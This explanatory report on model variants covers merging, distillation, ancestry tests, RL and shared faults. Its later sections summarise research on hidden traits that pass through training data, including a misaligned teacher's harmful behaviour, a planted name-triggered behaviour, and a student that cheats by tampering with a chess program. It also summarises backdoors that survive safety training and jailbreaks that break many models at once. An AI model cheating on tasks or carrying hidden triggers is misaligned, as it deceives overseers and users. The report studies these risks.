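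A successful merge is therefore good evidence that two variants still share much of their internal organisation. Similar answers are weaker evidence, since unrelated models can give them too. But variants of the same base don't always merge well. Wu and colleagues merged two supervised fine-tunes with seven billion weights each, then two RL models of the same size, and tested the merged models on school mathematics problems. With every standard merging method, the merged supervised model scored higher than the average of its two originals, and the merged RL model scored lower than the average of its two.

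Wu and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the changes. The two RL updates were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer. They conclude that separate RL runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

The result is weaker evidence of incompatibility than it looks. Two random directions in a space of millions of weights are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the measurement shows that the updates are dissimilar, not that they conflict. The supervised models also started with low scores, which left more room for merging to improve them. Wu and colleagues got much better merges of RL models with their own method. Where two updates overlap, this method favours the weights that matter more to the task.

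### Distillation across families

Distillation can be ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher model's answers. The student model learns to give a high probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Because this training uses only the teacher's outputs, the two models can have different sizes, designs and developers.

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting point for most of the models in the table, by training a small Qwen model on answers from its own, much larger R1. The result belongs to the Qwen family because it descends from Qwen's weights, although training changed about 97% of them. A family tree based on weights alone leaves out R1, even though much of what sets the model apart from other small Qwen models comes from DeepSeek.

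Distillation also seems able to add abilities. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which learning from a stronger teacher expanded the set of problems a model could solve, while RL on the model's own answers did not. Under some conditions, distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the teacher's text. So two models can behave very similarly without sharing any weights, and counting families by weights will sometimes overstate the number of independent systems.

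### Identifying a variant's parent

Uploaders often leave the parent field empty, and people have alleged that some supposedly original models are fine-tunes of somebody else's. Researchers have therefore developed ways to test the models themselves for evidence of ancestry. These tests also give evidence of how much a variant keeps from its parent.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test for an investigator who has the weights of both models. The investigator also needs the weights from which the suspected parent was itself trained, θ₀. The investigator combines all three sets of weights into an artificial model:

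θ(artificial) = θ₀ + θ(parent) − θ(child)

If the child came from the parent, the artificial model should represent the knowledge that fine-tuning removed or altered. That knowledge and what the child kept should together make up the parent's knowledge. To check this in language models, Shang and colleagues gave all three models the same 300 prompts and collected five responses to each. They converted the responses into lists of numbers, and a small trained network combined the child's list with the artificial model's. The closer the combination came to the parent's list, the stronger the evidence that the child came from the parent.

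The test recognised 97% of true parent-child pairs among variants of Llama 3.1 8B and accepted 2% of false pairs. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the figures were 99% and 1%. On variants from four other families, it recognised 98% to 99% of true pairs and accepted 1% to 3% of false pairs, but that check covered only 20 variants in all.

A model's measured similarity to its ancestors falls with each generation. In families of small image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. Most fine-tunes on the Hub have no fine-tuned parent on record, which means few lineages there are long enough for this decline to matter much.

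Distillation is a more serious problem because the new model doesn't inherit the original's weights. Shang and colleagues distilled image classifiers into smaller networks of a different design, then distilled these back into the original design so that they could run the test. When the smaller network had 65% accuracy, compared with about 90% for the original, the test detected 76% of cases. Shang and colleagues call this almost perfect, but the test missed about one copy in four. When the smaller network had 49% accuracy, the test detected only 36%. Deleting a large share of a language model's weights also hides its ancestry, but it badly damages the model. Training the child model on an unrelated model's answers to the test prompts weakens the test too, although the investigator can write new prompts.

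*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes a way to trace a model's ancestry without access to weights. The method compares the next word or token that each model predicts for about 100,000 unfinished English sentences. The investigator starts with a pool of possible ancestors and measures how often each disagrees with the model under investigation. A statistical test then checks whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, the investigator adds that candidate to the list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until no candidate stands out.

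The study tried this on 455 small language models from the Hub. In pools of 50 candidates that included two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. Testing the pool as a whole matters because errors add up when candidates are tested separately. With a 2% false-positive rate and 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, if the errors are independent. Rival methods that judged each candidate separately did produce more false matches as the pools grew.

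Larger pools of candidates are also more likely to include similar models, such as another from the true parent's family, which can replace the true parent on the list or appear alongside it. Repeated fine-tuning reduces how often a model agrees with its ancestors on the next token, but comparing the meanings of responses identifies grandparents more reliably.

The word "provable" also doesn't strictly apply to the 96% result for two ancestors, which is an experimental finding. The proof assumes that the true ancestors are all equally close to the target and closer than any other model, but in the study's data, parents are closer than grandparents.

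Both methods show that ordinary fine-tuning leaves recognisable traces of the parent in a model's behaviour. They provide less evidence of how similar the behaviour is overall, because a test with 100,000 prompts can detect a tendency for the two models to agree that no user would notice.

### Does post-training add abilities or bring them out?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a language model's knowledge and abilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples were enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. If they were right, variants of one base model would have much the same abilities and differ mainly in style and format. Hubinger's idea that fine-tuning mostly tells a general model which task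 to do is closely related, but it also covers the model's goals.

Critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. The dispute was partly about words, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score on the task. The program can contain training examples, adapter weights or a prompt, so the measure can compare different ways of adapting a model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit.

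They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models, and found that programs as short as 151 kilobytes could produce strong results on some of these tasks. That is less than the 262 kilobytes needed to store the two thin matrices in the LoRA example at 16 bits per number. Pretraining had put the ability within reach, but getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained still typically took megabytes or gigabytes. A post-trained model needed far less.

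The debate since 2025 has mostly been about RL. Researchers often measure a model by pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of success within *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts therefore has about a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. If RL raises that 5% to 60%, it makes the model far more useful without making any new problem solvable. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts, which suggests that much of the benefit of RL comes from solving problems more reliably that the base model could already solve.

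*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Some of its correct answers may have come from faulty reasoning, so the test probably slightly overstates the base model's ability.

RL raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10% to 19.3%. To find which token choices produced this gain, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran the base and RL models side by side. They let the base model write the answer but used the RL model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

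Making the base model favour its own more probable answers gave no consistent gain on these problems, so RL did more than make the model more confident in what it already preferred. The base model chose 96% of the tokens, but that figure understates the effect of the borrowed ones. Each borrowed token becomes part of the text from which the base model continues, and the borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of its answers. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out a good solution if another model makes certain decisions for it.

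There is also evidence that RL can do more. *KARL* (2026) used RL to train the open model GLM 4.5 Air to search for information. The trained agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), long RL training in the ProRL work let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. ProRL also produced some of the largest weight changes that Zhu and colleagues found after RL. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that short RL mainly taught the model to format its answers, but another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy under lenient marking from 30% to 41%.

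The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines one as a problem that the trained model can solve and the base model couldn't solve with unlimited attempts. Sixteen attempts are far too few to establish that. But the definition is too strict to be useful for ordinary language models. Unless the software blocks unlikely tokens, such a model gives every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write any solution that fits within its length limit. A more practical test is whether the base model could find the solution in a number of attempts that someone could realistically run.

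*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may reconcile these results. In its controlled experiments, where models had 128 attempts at each problem, RL produced real gains only when pretraining had not covered the task well and the RL training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. Standard mathematics and programming tests mostly contain kinds of problems that pretraining has covered, so base models catch up on them when given many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how RL could produce gains on other tasks. It argues that RL makes a model better at steps it can already do, which lets it produce longer chains of reasoning that it didn't produce before.

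The hypothesis therefore holds fairly well for light fine-tuning and short RL on familiar tasks, where variants mostly inherit their base model's abilities. It is much less convincing for long RL on unfamiliar tasks and for distillation from a stronger teacher. Continued training also has no natural point at which it stops producing a variant. If a developer trained a base model on trillions of new tokens, the result would still be a variant by descent, but few of its abilities might come from the original.

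### Small changes in weights and large changes in behaviour

None of these measurements can show on its own how differently a variant behaves. In the two-unit network that computes the size of a number, changing one outgoing weight from 1 to −1 makes the network output *x*, which is wrong for every negative number. Reversing the order of the units changes both incoming weights but doesn't change any output.

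Large models can be just as sensitive. RL turned DeepSeek's base model into a strong reasoner, yet Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of its weights had not changed. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, without changing any weights, by forcing it to begin each answer with the word "Alright". Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. A variant may therefore share nearly all its weights with its base model and still refuse different requests or pursue different aims, and only tests of its behaviour can rule that out.

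## What traits and weaknesses do variants inherit?

A variant starts with its parent's weights, and therefore its traits and faults, and keeps whatever later training doesn't change. A model can also pick up traits from another model when a developer trains it on text the other model wrote, including traits that nobody can find in the text. This happens most readily when both models come from the same base.

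Developers now routinely train models on other models' outputs. If variants of a base model can pass traits to each other this way, they may stay similar even after they have different owners.

### Traits hidden in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this effect and described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue short lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences and asked it about its favourite animal in many different wordings. "Loving owls" here means only naming owls often in reply to such questions.

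According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the peer-reviewed version, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This comparison is necessary because fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's answers about animals regardless of which model wrote the numbers. Cloud and colleagues got similar results when the teacher wrote code or worked through mathematics problems.

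Cloud and colleagues also tried a misaligned teacher. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences, but the student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another version, a teacher trained to write insecure code solved mathematics problems step by step, and they kept only the correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student of this teacher became misaligned, but students of well-behaved teachers did not.

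Cloud and colleagues checked whether the filters had missed signs of the trait. They asked language models to spot it in the data, and also showed a model the data in its prompt instead of training on it. Neither method detected the trait reliably, and reading many examples by hand revealed nothing.

The effect depended on which models they paired. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not a Qwen2.5 model. Different OpenAI models also mostly did not affect each other, except for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same checkpoint (a saved stage of training). If they are right, two products with different names and post-training were still similar enough for a preference to pass between them. The peer-reviewed paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals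 in data*, limits the effect to teachers and students with the same or "behaviourally matched" base models.

### Why shared weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. A simplified version needs only a few symbols. Let θ₀ be the weights from which teacher and student both start, and suppose that the teacher's training changes them by a small amount δ:

θ(teacher) = θ₀ + δ

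Now give both models the same input. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* records how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. Suppose that the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. That step is

step = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the student's step with the teacher's change, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results:

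δ · step = η‖*J*δ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step can't point away from the teacher's change.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the teacher's training has raised the weights by 1 and 2. On the input (1, −1), the teacher's output differs from the student's by 1 − 2 = −1, so the student's step is proportional to −1 × (1, −1), or (−1, 1). The first weight moves the wrong way, but the step as a whole still goes in the teacher's direction, because (1 × −1) + (2 × 1) = 1, which is positive. On the input (2, −1), the two outputs are equal and the student doesn't move at all, so the guarantee is only that the student doesn't move away from the teacher.

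The proof holds for any input, whether it is a question about owls or a list of numbers. The change δ contains everything that the teacher's training altered, so a student that moves along δ while training on one subject can pick up traits that appear on another. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs reflects every way the two models differ, and the student's own *J* is different too, so the guarantee no longer holds. But the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between unrelated models.

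It also covers only one very small step and doesn't show how large the effect will be after thousands. That size depends heavily on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A student with a rank-one LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to pass on the preference. Penalties that hold a student close to its original weights strengthened the transfer instead of preventing it. Many variant makers use LoRA, the method that passes on hidden traits most easily.

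*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of what the student learns. A model processes text as long lists of internal numbers, and an instruction to love cats shifts those numbers in a particular direction. In the paper's experiments, training on the teacher's sequences shifted the student's internal numbers in nearly the same direction. Undoing this shift in the trained student removed more than half of the preference.

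This would also explain why related models affect each other more. Separately trained models arrange their internal numbers differently, so a direction that corresponds to cats in one model may correspond to nothing in particular in another. Blank and colleagues found that a model's direction for a trait helped predict the numbers that the same model wrote under that trait. Directions transferred between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, helped much less and sometimes made the predictions worse.

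### Is a shared base necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the same-base condition much more thoroughly, using families of small models whose developers had varied one ingredient of pretraining at a time. Some of the Pythia models, which have 160 million weights, share random starting weights but were trained on the same text in a different order. Some of the OLMo models, which have about a billion weights, share starting weights but were trained on different collections of text.

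Tang and colleagues trained many students for each combination and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did for the same pair of models and animal. The table shows how often runs succeeded and the median gain in probability among those that did.

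| Models | What teacher and student share | Successful runs | Median gain among successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Order of training text only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | The whole pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
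| OLMo | Collection of training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Every row has more successes than chance would produce, so preferences can pass between models without a shared base. They passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different designs. But sharing the whole pretrained model helped far more than sharing any single ingredient. For OLMo, shared starting weights gave no clear advantage over a shared collection of text, or over sharing neither.

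Tang and colleagues use "starting weights" to mean the random numbers that a model has before pretraining. In the theorem, the term means the weights from which teacher and student begin their later training, which in Cloud and colleagues' experiments are those of a finished pretrained model. Two variants of one base therefore belong in the "whole pretrained model" rows. The other rows describe models that were pretrained separately, so weak transfer between them doesn't contradict the theorem.

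The Pythia medians also exaggerate the benefit of shared starting weights, because dogs account for 63% of the successes in the "starting weights only" row but 19% of those in the "neither" row. Of the animals Tang and colleagues tested, preferences for dogs passed on much more strongly than the others. For dogs alone, the medians are 49.0 points for the same model, 10.4 for shared starting weights and 5.6 for neither. Shared starting weights still help in Pythia, since they also made success more common (54% of dog runs against 14%), but they don't increase a typical successful gain sevenfold.

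These medians all exclude the failures. Tang and colleagues also searched a wide range of training settings, which helps show whether transfer can happen but doesn't reliably estimate how often it would happen in practice. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Small models may also pass on preferences just through how often they produce each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the Pythia teachers' sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. For OLMo, the share was 5% to 36%. But when Cloud and colleagues shuffled a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across its answers, most of the effect vanished. A tendency to produce certain numbers may well pass between unrelated models more easily than a pattern in their order.

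Experiments with larger models mostly support the original finding. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count letters, then fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron then counted correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% before fine-tuning. It was capable of learning the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between model families.

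The result changes when the student sees more than the teacher's finished text. In one common form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. With this method, Tang and colleagues passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. In 13 of the 30, the different model was a better teacher than one made from the student's own base. Much of this transfer was not very well hidden, though, because the probabilities include those for animal names. When they removed the names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

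Ordinary prose can also pass a preference from a model in one family to a model in another, even after filters have removed every explicit reference to it. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference from faint traces in such text. So a model distilled from another family's model can pick up its biases through the meaning of the text. Variants of the same base can also pick up traits from each other through a second channel, which doesn't depend on meaning and is hard for filters and human readers to detect.

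### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found, in tests with thirty colours, that students can also pick up preferences related to their teacher's, but these are still far from dangerous dispositions. Dubiński and colleagues tested three traits closer to what worries safety researchers, each time using a teacher and student with the same base model.

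The first was a skill, counting letters. Students of the letter-counting teacher were trained only on its answers to unrelated instructions, and in the best version their counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. No instruction that Dubiński and colleagues gave the original model improved its accuracy as much.

The second was a behaviour with a trigger. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and then trained students on number sequences it generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. They had learned when to answer in French from data that contained neither names nor French, and tests without a woman's name in the prompt would have missed the behaviour.

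The third was cheating. Dubiński and colleagues adjusted a teacher model so that it tampered with a chess program instead of trying to win fairly. Students trained on number sequences it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers.

These experiments show that complicated traits can pass between relatives, but not that they usually do. The main results for the French rule and the cheating came from training on the teacher's probabilities instead of its finished text. With finished text, the French rule needed fifty times as much data and appeared less often. The students also fell well short of their teachers in every experiment. Commercial training datasets are larger and more varied than those in these tests, and Dubiński and colleagues don't claim to know whether that would make the effect stronger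 or weaker.

### Measuring shared weaknesses

Models can also be vulnerable to the same attacks, here meaning inputs designed to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Developers usually test how often attacks succeed against one model at a time, which doesn't show whether the same attack would work on many models.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of this. They choose a share of a pool of models, such as half or all of it, and look for the smallest set of attacks that together compromise that share:

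systemic adversarial robustness = fewest distinct attacks needed ÷ number of models in the pool

Two pools of six models can differ in robustness even when every model in both is breakable. In the first pool, for example, one attack might break models 1 to 4 and another might break models 5 and 6. Two attacks then compromise the whole pool, so its robustness is 2/6, or 0.33, and one attack is enough for half of it (1/6, or 0.17). If each attack on the second pool breaks only one model, an attacker needs six attacks for the whole pool (6/6, or 1) and three for half (3/6, or 0.5). A test of individual models could rate the two pools the same, but the first is much closer to a monoculture, a population so alike that one fault or attack can affect most of its members.

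Finding the smallest set of attacks is too slow for real models, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat. This method can overestimate the number of attacks needed. Suppose one attack breaks models 1 to 4, a second breaks 1, 2 and 5, and a third breaks 3, 4 and 6. The method picks the first attack, then needs the other two to break models 5 and 6, although the second and third would have been enough. The published figures are upper limits, and the real pools may be easier to compromise.

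The researchers tested two pools of language models before and after training them on answers from a shared teacher model. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other had eight models from five developers. Both pools were trained first on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and then on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives average robustness over 100 harmful requests.

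| Pool | Share compromised | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 0.543 | 0.512 | 0.288 |
| Six models | Half | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.168 |
| Eight models | All | 0.676 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Eight models | Half | 0.255 | 0.186 | 0.175 |

The average number of attacks fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7 for the whole six-model pool, and from 5.4 to 4.1 and then to 3.8 for the eight-model pool. Neither teacher was consistently worse, since DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the damage in the larger pool and Opus 4.6 caused most of it in the smaller one.

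In a separate comparison, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared eight public models with versions that other people had trained on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. The results are harder to interpret because the originals and the later versions were given different sets of requests.

Part of the decline may come from fine-tuning making each model easier to break, rather than from the models sharing a teacher. Each attack would then break more models, and systemic robustness would fall even if the models' weaknesses were unrelated. In a third pool of ten small language models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while systemic robustness (for 85% of the pool) fell by 15.0%. The gap suggests that the models' weaknesses were becoming more alike but doesn't prove it, because the two percentages measure different things. A better test would compare this pool with one in which each model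 learned from a different teacher.

An experiment with twenty small programs that recognise handwritten digits gives cleaner evidence. After all twenty had trained on labels from one teacher model, an attacker needed far fewer distinct attacks to fool them, although each program was individually about as hard to fool as before. However, recognising digits is a much simpler task than refusing harmful requests.

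The language-model pools combined models from several bases that had learned from the same teacher. The results suggest that distillation can spread weaknesses from one family to another, so counting families will miss some shared weaknesses. Variants of a single base probably share more, since they also have in common most of what they learned in pretraining, but these results don't show how many.

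### Faults that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning mainly changes the behavior that its training examples address. A fault that none of the examples addresses is likely to remain, so a variant can inherit a fault that neither its maker nor the base model's developer knows about. The popularity of adapters probably makes this more common. Feng and colleagues cite a finding that models trained with LoRA, a type of adapter, keep more of their earlier abilities than fully fine-tuned models do.

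Hubinger's argument for homogeneity relies on this kind of persistence, and he later tested it with colleagues at Anthropic in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained language models to behave badly only under a particular condition and then gave them standard safety training. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. This supports his claim that later training can leave a model's underlying dispositions unchanged. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, and an accidental fault may be less stable. Safety training also has a different purpose from the fine-tuning that most variant makers do.

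Heavy retraining should remove more inherited traits than light fine-tuning does, and a developer who knows about a fault can train against it directly. Variants are therefore most likely to share faults that their developers don't know about.

### Repairing a shared base

Defenders of shared base models can reply that a fault in the base needs to be repaired only once. If a thousand companies each train their own model, a thousand teams have to look for faults, and many of them will do it badly. If they all build on one base, its developer and users can put far more effort into testing it, and everybody benefits from what they find. Programmers make the same case for widely used software libraries.

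Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies train separate models, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average one model will be faulty, and the chance that all 100 are faulty is practically zero. Now suppose the companies share one base, and better testing cuts the chance of a fault to 0.1%. The average number of faulty systems falls from 1 to 0.1, but whenever there is a fault, all 100 systems have it. The shared base is therefore better for faults whose damage simply adds up, but separate models are safer when a fault is disastrous only if it affects every system at once, as in Hubinger's concern about misalignment.

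The argument also depends on the repair reaching the systems in use. For closed models it mostly can, because the developer runs the weights on its own servers and can replace them for every customer at once, though customers' fine-tuned versions may still need new training. For open models, publishing a repaired base model does not change the copies people have already downloaded or the variants they have made from them.

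How much work a variant needs depends on how its maker produced it. Making a new quantized copy of the repaired base is easy. An adapter might work on the repaired base without changes if the repair altered few weights, though its maker would have to check. For a full fine-tune, the maker can repeat the training or try to add the repair with the same arithmetic that people use for merging:

θ(repaired variant) = θ(variant) + θ(repaired base) − θ(old base)

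Variants of one base model often merge well, so a repair that works in the base is reasonable to try in its variants. It might not work there, however, because fine-tuning has changed the weights around it.

Somebody also has to repair every variant. Uploaders often leave the parent field empty, so the base model's developer may not know which variants to warn about, although ancestry tests could find some of them. Companies that copied a model to their own servers are even harder to reach. Downloads are concentrated among a few accounts that repackage other developers' models. If those accounts acted quickly, many new downloads could soon be repaired versions, though old copies would keep running elsewhere.

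Subliminal learning could also bring back a fault that a company has repaired in its variant, if the company later fine-tunes the variant on text from a related model that still has the fault. This could happen even if the text looks harmless and passes every filter. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* suggests that safety evaluations may have to examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave. Many variants on the Hub have no record of these origins.

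## Do related models make the same mistakes more often than unrelated ones?

A second AI system is most useful as a safeguard when it gets right what the first one gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 20% of questions wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and five such models would all be wrong on only 0.03%. If the models make exactly the same mistakes, they are all wrong on 20% of questions however many there are, so adding models gives no protection.

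Variants of one base model start with the same knowledge and gaps, so their mistakes should overlap more than those of unrelated models. The evidence mostly supports this. But models from different developers also share a surprising number of mistakes, so replacing variants with separately trained models would reduce this overlap less than one might expect.

### Separate teams and shared algorithms

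Long before language models, some engineers working on safety-critical software had several teams write the same program separately and used the majority output, assuming that the teams' mistakes would be independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence task, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the task were hard for everyone, and different programmers made mistakes in similar places.

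The 27 programs shared no code. Zero correlation is therefore probably too much to expect even of AI models that share no weights.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. According to the summary of their work in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

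In an example with invented figures, two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is much better than the others. A coin toss decides which firm picks first. An algorithm ranks the best applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and third 20% of the time. Each firm also has its own recruiter, who ranks the best applicant first 52% of the time, second 24% of the time and third 24% of the time. The recruiters' mistakes are independent of each other and of the algorithm's.

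| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the best applicant | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 41.4% | 82.7% |
| One uses the algorithm, the other its recruiter | 46.8% (algorithm), 38.8% (recruiter) | 85.6% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, both do worse than before, because an applicant the algorithm wrongly ranks last has no second chance. The result depends on the algorithm being only slightly better than the recruiters. If it were nearly perfect, both firms would gain from sharing it. Businesses choosing a base model may be in a similar position, since each has good reason to pick the best one available, even if they would all be safer using a variety of models.

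### The component-sharing hypothesis

Companies that build on the same base model usually change it in some way, so they share parts of a system and not the whole. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), proposed that this is enough to cause trouble. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same components, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same people. They measured this with a ratio:

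homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were independent

If two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be wrong on 4% of cases. If both are wrong on 8%, the ratio of observed to expected shared errors is 2. A ratio of 1 means that the models fail together as often as independent models would.

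Bommasani and colleagues trained groups of small models on loan and census records, giving the models in each group either the same records or different records from the same source. As predicted, models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often.

Sharing a base model gave mixed results. In one experiment, Bommasani and colleagues trained some classifiers from scratch and built others from CLIP, a base model for images and text, to detect earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The classifiers trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suspect that these classifiers learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training kept its variants from doing so. If so, systems that share a base model can be less alike than systems trained from scratch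 on the same narrow data.

They also adapted RoBERTa, an older language model, to several text tasks. Failures were more homogeneous when they kept its weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they fine-tuned it. But a method that updated 0.08% as many weights as full fine-tuning gave about the same homogeneity, so the number of shared weights was a poor predictor of how homogeneous the failures were.

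These experiments are weak evidence about today's variants. The models are tiny by current standards, and the text experiment didn't include models trained from scratch. The classifiers in each group also did different tasks, so they had less opportunity to make the same mistake than two variants that answer the same question.

### Measuring agreement in mistakes

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models picking among those three at random would agree a third of the time.

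Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, called CAPA, is:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models would choose the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is what two independent models would reach. If they give the right answer average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each question has *m* options, then:

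expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*m* − 1)

The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers questions on which they happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and a positive κ means that they agree more often.

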